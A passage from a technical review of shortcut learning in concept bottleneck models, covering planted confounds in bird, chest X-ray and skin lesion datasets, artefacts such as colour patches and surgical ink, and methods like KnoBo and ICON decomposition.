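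This experiment tests the effect of missing knowledge, not contamination, because the random numbers were unrelated to the image noise and so could not encourage a model to use it. The two methods also gave different results when Wang and colleagues linked the noise directly to the true species, so that it carried information found in neither the listed nor the unlisted concepts. In that case, CCM RES did worse than the standard network on the biased images and on some of the clean tests, while CCM EYE still beat the standard network on clean images.

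### Coloured backgrounds

In TravelingBirds and in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the planted link had no deliberate exceptions in the training data. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, used a weaker link. They put each bird on a plain coloured background and randomly assigned each species a colour, which appeared with 80% probability in training. The probability was also 80% in the in-domain test images, but only 30% in the out-of-domain images.

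During training, their own model, coop-CBM, also predicts the species through an extra output, directly from the features used for the concepts. The final prediction still uses only the concepts. An optional second loss makes the features of two images more similar if the images share a concept value and less similar if they don't.

| Model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
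| Standard network | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2% | 30.8% |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% |
| coop-CBM with the second loss | 85.8% | 36.2% |

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou describe the concept-based models as robust to spurious correlations in the background. All of these models beat the standard network out of domain, but each lost about 50 percentage points. The independent bottleneck's advantage was only 3.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of more than two points on each figure.

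A model that used only the colour would be right about 80% of the time in-domain and 30% out-of-domain if it could distinguish all 200 random colours, though some would be hard to tell apart. Every model in the table is within seven points of both figures, and the independent bottleneck is the closest. We would expect these results if the models relied mainly on colour, but they don't prove that the models did.

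The bottlenecks' accuracy collapsed even though one in five training images could break the link between colour and species. Relative to their in-domain accuracy, they did far worse than in Wang and colleagues' experiment with clean concepts. A plain colour may be easier to learn than the shape of a bill. Sharing concepts between species also seems to have helped less than in TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds were varied scenes.

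The same paper includes a two-class test in which models classify celebrity photographs as male or female, with blonde hair linked to women in the training data. Out of domain, the standard network was 76.3% accurate. The independent and sequential bottlenecks, which train the concept predictor without the label, gave no protection, with accuracies of 76.2% and 76.1%. Joint training reached 80.1% and coop-CBM 81.3%.

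Bottlenecks had no general advantage on unfamiliar images. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also altered bird photographs in seven ways, including blur, fog and lower contrast, without linking any of them to a species. The standard network averaged 63.3% accuracy, and the three plain bottlenecks averaged between 61.8% and 63.4%. The benefit in the background tests therefore seems to come from weakening the link between background and species, not from recognizing birds better in general.

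### Noise in the concept values

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also planted a shortcut in the concepts themselves. They added random noise to the yes-or-no concept values at ten strengths, each used for a group of twenty species, so the strength revealed something about the species. The independent bottleneck's accuracy fell from 76.0% in their ordinary bird experiment to 69.7% with the noise. The accuracy of coop-CBM with the second loss fell from 84.1% to 72.7%, which was still the highest of any model they tested with the noise, but the drop was nearly twice the independent bottleneck's.

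This experiment mixes two problems, because the noise both creates a shortcut and makes the concept values less accurate. Poor annotations can be very damaging even without a shortcut. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 40% noise in the birds' concept labels cut species accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%. Unlike contamination, such a failure would be obvious on ordinary test data.

### Synthetic benchmarks

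Bird photographs have fixed annotations of uncertain quality, so it is hard to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in its data. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built two new benchmarks. One has drawings of two fictional types of robot, and the other has Sudoku boards that a model must judge valid or invalid. Researchers can vary the kind of data, the rule that links concepts to labels, how finely the concepts divide the robots' features, who chooses and annotates the concepts, how many annotations are wrong or missing, and who makes the interventions.

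They tested a distribution shift rather than a planted shortcut. Only six of the ten kinds of feet appear among the training robots, while all ten appear among the test robots. Each robot comes in four colour versions, but the colours carry no information about its type.

A robot's type depends on whether its feet are pointy or flat. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a bottleneck that had this concept with one that had a separate concept for each of the six familiar kinds of feet, such as "flat square". An ordinary network was right 88% of the time.

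| Concepts | No interventions | Every concept corrected on selected robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy or flat feet | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six kinds of feet | 77.6% | 85.7% |

The second bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network even after the corrections. For the 40% of test robots with unfamiliar feet, all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent, so the label predictor has no information about whether the feet are pointy. After the corrections, its accuracy was 77% on these robots and 92% on the rest, compared with 91% and 93% with the broader concept. This supports Koh and colleagues' warning about arbitrary concept sets. In this example, both sets describe the training robots correctly, so annotation errors do not explain the difference.

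Correcting concepts labelled by CLIP caused another kind of failure. Doing so on the selected robots lowered a label-free bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried replacing the model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which discarded the exact scores but left every answer the same. This lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the robots that received interventions, compared with 14.7 points when the true values were used. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing the information leaked through the exact scores, rather than from correcting wrong concepts.

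The robots would suit a direct test of contamination because the generator already controls their colours. One of the concepts is whether a robot has knees, which are so hard to see in the 32-pixel images that the detector does no better than chance. If most training robots with knees were blue, a network could reach high concept accuracy for "has knees" from colour alone. Changing the colours at test time would then show how much of that accuracy came from the shortcut.

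## Chest X-ray and skin datasets with built-in confounds

Researchers can create a shortcut in a medical image dataset without editing the images, by choosing which patients go into the training set. If every patient with one disease is a man and every patient with another is a woman, sex becomes a shortcut. A test set with the opposite pairing then shows which models rely on it.

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) created ten tasks with built-in confounds, five with chest X-rays and five with skin lesion images. They used these tasks to test KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottleneck"), which takes its concepts from medical literature.

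### Ten tasks with reversed links

Each task has two classes and two groups of patients. In the training and validation images, each class comes entirely from a different group. The test images reverse this pairing. The X-ray tasks use the public NIH-CXR and CheXpert collections, and the model must either distinguish atelectasis from pleural effusion or detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding. The skin tasks use the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the model must classify lesions as benign or malignant.

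Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with several other models, including these:

- ViT-L/14 is an ordinary image network, trained end to end on each task.
- The linear probe keeps a pretrained ViT-L/14 fixed and fits a linear classifier to its features.
- LSL trains the network on the same concept data as KnoBo, but then fits a linear classifier to the network's features, with no bottleneck.
- PCBM-h is a hybrid version of the post-hoc bottleneck, with a side channel.
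- LaBo is an annotation-free bottleneck whose concepts come from a language model.

The table shows average accuracy in percent. The "ordinary" columns are averages over five other datasets of each image type, which Yang and colleagues split at random.

| Model | X-ray, in-domain | X-ray, out-of-domain | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, in-domain | Skin, out-of-domain | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
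| ViT-L/14 | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

The two kinds of accuracy can be combined to estimate how far a model follows the confound. In-domain and out-of-domain images have opposite pairings, so the average of the two accuracies is the accuracy on a population where group and class are unrelated. For ViT-L/14 on X-rays, that is 57%. Following the patient's group is always right in-domain and always wrong out-of-domain, so in the same population the share of predictions that match the group is

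(in-domain accuracy + 100 − out-of-domain accuracy) / 2.

For ViT-L/14, 90% of predictions matched the group, so they mostly reflected the group and only slightly the disease. For KnoBo, 74% of predictions matched the disease and 65% matched the group. An out-of-domain accuracy below 50% means a model's predictions match the group more often than the disease.

Yang and colleagues selected the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy, as a developer who didn't know about the confound would. This favours versions that use the shortcut, because the validation images have the same pairing as the training images.

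The KnoBo paper reports that KnoBo beats fine-tuned models on the confounded data by 32.4% on average. This figure is the mean of its leads over ViT-L/14, which are 41.8 percentage points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. KnoBo's lead over the linear probe is smaller, at 28 points on X-rays and 18 on skin lesions, and its lead over LSL is only 4 and 11.

### Why the three bottlenecks differ

PCBM-h used the same concepts as KnoBo, but its accuracy was almost identical to the linear probe's. The medically relevant concepts therefore gave it no measurable protection against the confounds.

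One reason is the side channel, which works much like the second component of CCM RES and can learn the patient's sex directly from the image features. The other reason is that PCBM-h takes its concept values from a CLIP model that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on medical images, whereas KnoBo trains a separate predictor for each concept.

LaBo has no side channel, but it chooses its concepts using the confounded data. A language model proposes candidates for each task, and an algorithm picks a subset that helps classify the training images. A concept whose score reveals the patient's age or hospital will look useful, so the algorithm can favour spurious and contaminated concepts. LaBo also uses CLIP scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its weakness comes from the selection.

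The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent for each task.

| Images and confound | Groups | ViT-L/14 | PCBM-h | LaBo | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, sex | men / women | 30.9 | 45.6 | 51.3 | 78.6 |
| X-ray, age | up to 30 / 60 and over | 3.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 38.8 |
| X-ray, position | standing / lying | 2.7 | 17.0 | 24.3 | 45.3 |
| X-ray, race | white / Black | 48.2 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
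| X-ray, dataset | NIH-CXR / CheXpert | 0.1 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 52.3 |
| Skin, sex | men / women | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 79.7 |
| Skin, age | up to 30 / 70 and over | 61.3 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin, body site | head / extremities | 38.3 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 58.8 |
| Skin, skin colour | light / dark | 59.2 | 66.5 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Skin, hospital | Barcelona / Vienna | 10.0 | 26.8 | 8.6 | 77.5 |

KnoBo's five skin results average 71.9%, slightly above the 70.5% average that Yang and colleagues report. The test sets contain only 260 to 1,000 images, so LaBo's three-point lead on skin colour is within sampling error.

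The source of the image was the most damaging confound for the ordinary network, ViT-L/14, which classified only 0.1% of the reversed X-rays correctly when one disease came from NIH-CXR and the other from CheXpert. LaBo did even worse than ViT-L/14 on the skin task with two hospitals. Developers can easily create this confound by accident, for example by taking images of a rare disease from one hospital and healthy controls from another.

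### How KnoBo works and which parts matter

KnoBo has three parts:

1. **Concepts from documents.** Starting with the names of the classes, a search engine retrieves passages from 5.5 million PubMed articles. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions about visible signs, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", and each new concept becomes the next search query. From about 200 candidates, Yang and colleagues keep the 150 whose predictors are most accurate.
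2. **Separately trained concept predictors.** For each concept, a language model reads 2,000 reports and decides whether the concept is present. A logistic regression then learns to predict that answer from the features of the accompanying image. The X-rays and their reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a different collection from the ones used in the ten tasks.
3. **A prior on the weights.** A language model decides whether each concept should count for or against each class. The label predictor is a linear layer, and its training loss includes a penalty for weights that disagree with those decisions.

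With N classes, K concepts, a weight matrix W, and a matrix P of expected signs (+1 or −1), the penalty is

L_prior = (1 / NK) · Σ |tanh(W) − P|,

where the sum runs over all weights. If a concept should count in favour of a class, a weight of 2 contributes almost nothing to the sum, a weight of 0 contributes 1, and a weight of −2 contributes 1.96.

The second part protects the concept predictor g by training it separately from the confounded task. The third constrains the label predictor f, which makes it harder to use a concept against its medical meaning but doesn't help when a contaminated concept has the correct sign.

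Yang and colleagues changed these parts one at a time. The table shows their overall score, which gives equal weight to the ordinary datasets and to the average of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy on the confounded ones.

| Version of KnoBo | X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| CLIP scores in place of trained concept predictors | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| No prior on the weights | 71.7 | 78.1 |
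| Concepts from GPT-4 without any documents | 72.9 | 77.7 |
| Concepts from textbooks instead of PubMed | 72.4 | 77.9 |

The trained concept predictors contributed the most, and the documents added little. For X-rays, concepts from textbooks did slightly worse than concepts that GPT-4 produced from memory. On the confounded skin tasks alone, GPT-4 scored 78.4% without documents and 78.3% with PubMed. Taking concepts from documents is still useful because a doctor can check the passage each one came from.

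LSL's results also suggest that the separate training data matter more than the bottleneck, at least for X-rays. LSL learned from the same concept data but passed all its features to the label predictor, and still reached 55.1% out of domain, close to KnoBo's 58.8%. On skin lesions, the bottleneck seems to have helped more. LSL also did worse than KnoBo on the ordinary datasets, especially for X-rays.

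Yang and colleagues argue instead that ordinary networks fail because their architectures lack a suitable prior for medical images, meaning a built-in tendency to find the right features. As evidence, they fitted linear classifiers to the features of untrained networks. Features from an untrained ViT-L/14 gave 30.7% accuracy on natural photographs, compared with 16.0% for raw pixels, but 50.6% on X-rays, compared with 53.2% for pixels. This shows that the architecture alone doesn't help with X-rays, but it is weak evidence about pretrained networks, whose features are much better. A missing prior also isn't needed to explain the failures, because when a confound is perfect, the training labels can't separate the disease from the group.

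### Are the separate training data clean?

KnoBo's accuracy was below 50% on two of the ten tasks, age (38.8%) and position (45.3%). The position test has only 300 images, so its margin of error is about 6 points and the true accuracy could be 50%. The age result, from 500 images, is clearly below chance. LSL scored 53.8% on age, so the concept data don't make this failure inevitable.

Training the concept predictors on other data helps only if the confound isn't correlated with the concepts in that data, which is doubtful for age and position. Some patients in the MIMIC-CXR images that Yang and colleagues used had to lie down, and patients who can't stand are often sicker. Lying down also makes the heart look bigger, so a radiology report may mention an enlarged heart partly because of the patient's position. Older patients also tend to have more findings. A concept predictor trained on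 these reports could learn to treat signs of age or position as evidence of disease.

The features of similar networks do contain this information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) used linear classifiers to predict patients' sex, age and race from the features of three pretrained image encoders. On CheXpert, the area under the ROC curve was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age, and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. KnoBo's concept predictors are also linear classifiers on pretrained features, so they could use the same information, although the study doesn't show that they do. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites an experiment in which models classified chest X-rays well with the lungs masked out, so the features that models rely on can even lie outside the lungs.

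This can matter even if no single concept looks contaminated. Suppose that young and old patients with the same findings differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 150 concept values, and that the values otherwise vary independently. A patient's age group could then be predicted from one concept with only 52% accuracy, but from all 150, combined optimally by the label predictor, with 73% accuracy. The prior on the weights should limit this, because it discourages weight signs that make the small differences add up.

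No large collection of skin lesion images with reports existed, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write captions for 56,590 ISIC images. None of these images appear in the test tasks, but they come from the same archive as the test images. If the captioned images include both hospitals, with no link between hospital and concept, that would help explain KnoBo's 77.5% on the hospital task. It would also mean that KnoBo might do worse on images from a hospital outside the archive.

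The captions may contain shortcuts too. In one example, GPT-4V estimated the size of a lesion from a scale in the picture. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes rulers and pen markings as common shortcuts in skin images, partly because institutions mark lesions differently. Large multimodal models can also rely on such cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined how one model distinguished normal from abnormal chest X-rays and found that a top concept was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

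Some concepts were spurious by definition. Two medical students reviewed samples of concepts from all the sources that Yang and colleagues had tried. The skin concepts they judged irrelevant included "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" and one about lesions on the face and scalp. In the body-site task, the answers to these questions only identify an image's group, so a model could answer them perfectly and still misclassify every test image. One possible repair is to remove such concepts, which Enouen and Galhotra report improves worst-group accuracy on ISIC in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*.

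KnoBo's final selection of 150 concepts may add to the problem, because the concept predictors with the highest held-out accuracy aren't necessarily the cleanest.

### Concept scores without concept training

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler bottleneck in a similar way a year before KnoBo, in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that natural-language concepts reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations, even without a trained concept predictor.

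Their method asks GPT-4 for the visual signs of each disease and turns each sign into a vector tᵢ with BioViL, a vision-language model specialised in medicine. BioViL also represents each position p in the X-ray by a vector V_p. The value of concept i is the average similarity over all P positions,

sᵢ = (1/P) · Σ_p cos(tᵢ, V_p),

and a linear layer predicts the label from these values. That layer is the only part that Yan and colleagues train.

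They built four confounded tasks:

- In NIH-gender, the training set has men with atelectasis and women with effusion, and the test set has the reverse.
- In NIH-age, the normal training X-rays are from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over. The test set has the reverse.
- NIH-agemix has the same test pairing, but 10% of the training images in each class break the pattern.
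- Covid-mix asks the model to tell Covid-19 from other pneumonia. The Covid images come from the same pool in training and testing, but the pneumonia images come from different medical systems.

The table shows accuracy on the test sets in percent.

| Model | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | Covid-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Linear classifier on BioViL features | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
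| Post-hoc bottleneck | 77.4 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 78.9 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 47.4 |
| Yan and colleagues' bottleneck | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

Yan and colleagues' bottleneck was the best on all four tasks, but not all of the improvement came from the concepts. On NIH-gender, switching from the standard network to BioViL's features added 50 points, and the concepts added another 8. The concepts helped much more on the age tasks.

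The out-of-domain accuracy for age is hard to judge without the in-domain accuracy, because a coin flip would also score 50% on a reversed test and beat every other model in the NIH-age column. Yang and colleagues say that this bottleneck's robustness came with severely reduced in-domain performance.

Yan and colleagues also tested the same method with two other vision-language models in place of BioViL. On NIH-age, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 20.1% with MedCLIP, another medical model, and to 15.0% with the general-purpose CLIP. On NIH-gender, it fell from 79.6% to 42.0% with MedCLIP and 35.8% with CLIP. Putting features into words is therefore not enough if their scores vary with the confound. CLIP did slightly better than BioViL on Covid-mix, so BioViL isn't the better scorer for every confound.

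The wording of the concepts also mattered, at least for age. Concepts written by radiologists scored 44.8% on NIH-age, and concepts that GPT-4 extracted from MIMIC-CXR reports scored 38.5%. All the concept sets scored about 79% on NIH-gender. It's unclear why GPT-4's own concepts did better than the radiologists' on age.

In NIH-agemix, a tenth of the training images break the pattern found in NIH-age, but this helped little. The standard network's accuracy rose by about 10 points but stayed far below chance, and Yan and colleagues' bottleneck gained less than 3 points. Fish and LISA, two methods designed to reduce reliance on confounds, reached only 17.0% and 14.2% accuracy on NIH-agemix, although both received labels for the confound.

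Covid-mix isn't a reversed test, and the scores near 50% are probably due to patient age. The pneumonia images for training come from a dataset of children aged one to five, so a network could learn to label any X-ray of a small child "pneumonia" and everything else "Covid-19". The pneumonia images in the test set come from NIH-CXR, so such a network would label nearly every test image "Covid-19" and be right about half the time.

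### Oedema and the patient's sex

Wang and colleagues tested their concept credible models on MIMIC-CXR by varying the correlation between a confound and the label. The task was to detect pulmonary oedema (excess fluid in the lungs), and the confound was the patient's sex. They removed some women with oedema and some men without it from the training set, which raised the correlation between being male and having oedema to 0.65. If both sexes and both diagnoses were equally common, 82.5% of patients would be either men with oedema or women without it.

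They then resampled the test set to give correlations from 1, where all the men and none of the women have oedema, to −1, where all the women and none of the men do. All the methods, including the concept bottleneck, got considerably worse as the correlation moved towards −1. CCM EYE did best across the range. Its advantage over the bottleneck was clearest when the test correlation was close to the training one, and over the other methods when the correlation was reversed.

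Wang and colleagues call the decline inevitable because sex carries information about oedema that the concepts don't, which violates their redundancy condition.

Wang and colleagues trained a network to detect an enlarged heart and used the 2,048 values in its last layer as the concepts. Heart disease can lead to oedema, so these features should be relevant. But they aren't concepts in the usual sense, because none of them has a name and a doctor couldn't check or correct them. Nothing stops them from encoding the patient's sex, either.

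The experiment follows Wang and colleagues' advice to learn concepts from a related task where the shortcut is unlikely to matter. The correlation between being male and having an enlarged heart was only −0.025, so sex was little help to the network in making its predictions. But a network can keep information that is of little use for its own task. Once oedema was correlated with sex in the training data, the label predictor could use any trace of sex in the 2,048 features. A bottleneck with a few named findings would have fewer features that could carry that information, but this experiment didn't include one.

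### Newer tests and ordinary shifts between datasets

Researchers have continued to build tests that reverse or remove confounds, though often for other kinds of models. *MIMM-X* (Fay, 2025) uses three test conditions: the same correlation as in training, the inverse correlation, and no correlation. One task links pleural effusion to sex. The condition with no correlation is useful because it is closer to practice than a complete reversal is.

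*SpurBreast* (2025), a dataset of breast MRI scans, shows that some confounds affect models much more than others. In its experiments, models reached nearly 100% validation accuracy when the label was correlated with the scanner's magnetic field strength, but only about 50% on test images without that correlation. The vertical alignment of the image had the same effect. When the confound was ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' X-ray tasks, the source of the image hurt performance more than race did.

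Recent medical bottlenecks aren't always tested this way. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, warn that label predictors can learn spurious links between concepts and diseases, and allow only links that a radiologist has approved. On held-out MIMIC-CXR images, their model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a version that learned links freely and 0.68 for a standard network. All the bottlenecks they compared used the same concept predictor, trained in the usual way, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Rafferty and colleagues used only X-rays taken in the standard standing position, which rules out position as a confound but leaves out patients who can't stand.

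A reversed test is good at detecting reliance on a shortcut, but greatly exaggerates the loss to expect at another hospital. No hospital has only healthy old people and sick young ones. A rough calculation with Yang and colleagues' results gives a better idea of the practical trade-off. If a share s of a new hospital's patients fit the training pattern, a model's accuracy there would be about

s · (in-domain accuracy) + (1 − s) · (out-of-domain accuracy).

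ViT-L/14 would beat KnoBo on X-rays only if more than about 86% of the patients fitted the pattern, and on skin lesions only if more than about 70% did. Both figures assume models trained on completely confounded data. With less confounded training data, ViT-L/14 would probably rely less on the shortcut and do better.

He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, measured how well bottlenecks perform under naturally occurring differences between datasets. They trained bottlenecks on skin images from the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset and tested them on Diverse Dermatology Images, which has more varied skin tones and less common diseases. They also trained bottlenecks to classify white blood cells and tested them on two datasets with different stains and imaging devices. The table shows accuracy in percent for two underlying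 networks.

| Task and test data | VGG16 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, same dataset | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Skin, other dataset | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Blood cells, same dataset | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Blood cells, Scirep dataset | 84.1 | 80.3 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC dataset | 75.1 | 37.4 |

The skin bottlenecks lost 10 to 15 points, far less than LaBo's average loss of 38 points in the reversed skin tasks. But on blood cells, one model lost 62 points even though no confound was reversed. This was partly because the cytoplasm was mostly blue in the training images, while the stain turned it pink in the RaabinWBC images. The colour correctly describes the new images, but its link with cell type had changed.

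Clinical knowledge did not reliably help with these shifts. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) proposed aligning a bottleneck with clinical knowledge during training to improve its performance on unfamiliar data. When He and colleagues added this to their models, out-of-domain accuracy fell in four of six comparisons. The largest fall was for the ResNet34 model on RaabinWBC, from 37.4% to 16.7%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five cell types.

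## Shortcuts found in unaltered medical and driving data

Experiments with pasted backgrounds and reversed test sets show what models do when researchers choose a strong shortcut and make it available. Medical archives also contain cues that nobody planted, such as stickers, ink and tubes. Finding such a cue doesn't show that a model relies on it. The most direct test is to add the cue to an image or remove it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

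### Coloured patches in skin images

Some skin images in the ISIC archive include a coloured patch beside the lesion, which photographers use to calibrate colours. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones, so a patch in these data always indicates a benign lesion.

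Nauta and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the images and then edited the test images. They removed patches from benign images with an inpainting model, which fills a gap with plausible skin. They also pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out any in which the patch would have covered the lesion. Finally, they used the inpainting model to remove every patch from the training data and retrained the classifier.

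| Test images | Original classifier correct | Retrained classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same images, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, without patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Same images, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

With the patches added, the original classifier missed 78% of the cancers it had caught before. The paper's figure of 69.5% is the share of all 361 images. Covering useful skin doesn't explain the misses, because inpainting the same areas had little effect.

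The retrained classifier had never seen a patch, so it can't have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Yet its accuracy on malignant images fell by 33 points when patches were added. Nauta and colleagues suggest that this was because the patches were unfamiliar to it. If an unfamiliar object can lower accuracy that much, only about half of the original classifier's 70-point drop can be confidently attributed to the shortcut.

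A newer study found the patches without looking for them, and it used an annotation-free bottleneck. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a vision-language model to describe images in terms that set them apart from other images. The model writes several descriptions c of an image x, and CLIP turns each description into a vector t and each image into a vector v. The score of a description is

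R(c, x) = log [ exp(t · v / τ) / Σ exp(t · v′ / τ) ],

where the sum runs over all images in the batch, v′ is the vector of each of those images, and τ is a constant. A description that fits every image equally well gets a low score. Training then makes the high-scoring descriptions more likely. The score rewards whatever is distinctive, whether or not it is medically relevant, which makes the method good at naming artefacts.

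Xiang and colleagues trained the model only on unlabelled nature photographs. When they applied it to 29,967 ISIC images, it produced concepts such as "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker", although they had given it no information about patches. A linear classifier then predicted the diagnosis from CLIP's scores for the concepts. When the researchers added a patch to malignant images that this bottleneck had classified correctly, its prediction changed to benign in 74.9% of cases. That is close to the 78% for Nauta and colleagues' ordinary network, though the two studies used different images and classifiers.

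To remove the influence of spurious concepts such as "green circular patch", Xiang and colleagues ranked groups of similar concepts by how well they identified images from one collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. They used the top ten groups to flag 6,463 training images, removed those images and retrained the linear classifier. On images with an added patch, the error rate fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. The model found the patch concepts without prompting, but the researchers used labels to choose which ones to filter on.

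The filter caught 83.4% of the images from that collection, so about 1,200 remained in the training data. These images may explain part of the remaining error, and so may the unfamiliarity that affected Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier. A weaker shortcut may also not be the only reason for the 15-point improvement. Nearly all the removed images were benign, so the retrained classifier saw a higher share of malignant lesions and may have become more likely to predict cancer in general. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would separate the two effects.

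### Surgical ink

Dermatologists often mark suspicious-looking lesions with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so the ink tends to appear beside cancers. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* examined whether OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images, uses the ink as a cue.

The method starts with a list of up to 20,000 common English words, supplemented with dermatological terms. CLIP scores how well each word fits each test image, and a linear regression finds the direction in the model's internal activations that best predicts those scores. The influence of a concept is then

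ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · v,

where aᵢ is the model's activation for image i, v is the concept's direction, and S is the log-probability of the answer "malignant". A positive ψ means that a small step in the concept's direction makes that answer more likely.

This calculation measures the model's sensitivity to a concept rather than how often the concept and the answer occur together, a difference that matters when a correlation changes. The researchers trained models on artificial images in which a feature appeared with a negative label, then examined them on images in which it appeared with a positive one. Their method correctly identified the feature's effect as negative in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations alone. The researchers' method did not work for features defined by position in the image.

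On real skin images, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" were among the concepts that most increased the predicted probability of cancer. Purpura and petechiae are spots caused by bleeding under the skin, but the images that best matched these concepts showed ink. The ranking also suggested that ink should affect predictions on dark skin whether or not the prompt included example diagnoses, but on light skin only when the prompt had no examples.

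To test this, the researchers generated images of skin without lesions and added four purple dots to each. The model's predictions changed as the ranking had suggested. This is good evidence that the dots caused the change, but not that the model treated them as surgical ink. The prompt was about a lesion, and the dots were the only things in the image that could be mistaken for one. Adding ink beside real benign lesions would be a better test.

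The "purpura" result is relevant to post-hoc bottlenecks because they use the same kind of linear directions. If a bottleneck included this direction, the concept would be contaminated. A dermatologist would see a high value for purpura, a legitimate clinical sign, when the model had detected a pen mark.

### Separating a shortcut from whatever goes with it

Audits of real data are difficult because many patient characteristics are correlated. A model that relies on sex will appear to rely on income too if men and women in the data have different incomes. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by analysing all the concepts together, along with the outcome the model predicts.

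For each layer of a network, the method finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of activations that correlate as strongly as possible. It removes what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder. Within each pair, it adds the concepts one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, and for each counts only the variance that earlier concepts have not explained. Any remaining variance counts as unexplained.

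If a layer's output depends only on sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex, then income alone explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variance in the output. A method that tests concepts separately would therefore flag income. ICON accounts for sex first and, since sex explains all the variance, attributes none of it to income.

The same rule can hide a real shortcut. For example, a "bone spur" predictor might compute 0.6C + 0.4S, where C is the true spur and S is the scanner, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, as in the example of the 1,000 X-rays. If these are the only two concepts in the audit, ICON attributes 94% of the variance to the spur and only 6% to the scanner, because the spur comes first and is assigned all the variance they share. In data where scanner and spur are unrelated, the scanner's share would be 31%. A small share is therefore reassuring only if the audit data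 don't contain the suspected correlation.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin cancer images from ISIC in which they had planted a shortcut. They added the image of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. Across these versions, the lens's share of the explained variance in the network's final output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then audited the network trained without lens images, using test images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. In the last two layers, ICON put the lens's share below 1% at every level of correlation, while a linear probe put it as high as 12%. The experiment shows that ICON can distinguish a shortcut the model has learned from a correlation in the audit data, but it doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are.

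Rane and colleagues' brain scan results come from natural data. A network they trained to recognise binge drinkers from MRI scans was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using ICON, they attributed the network's final output mainly to sex, and drinking itself explained almost nothing more. When they retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The subset also had fewer training scans, which may account for some of the fall.

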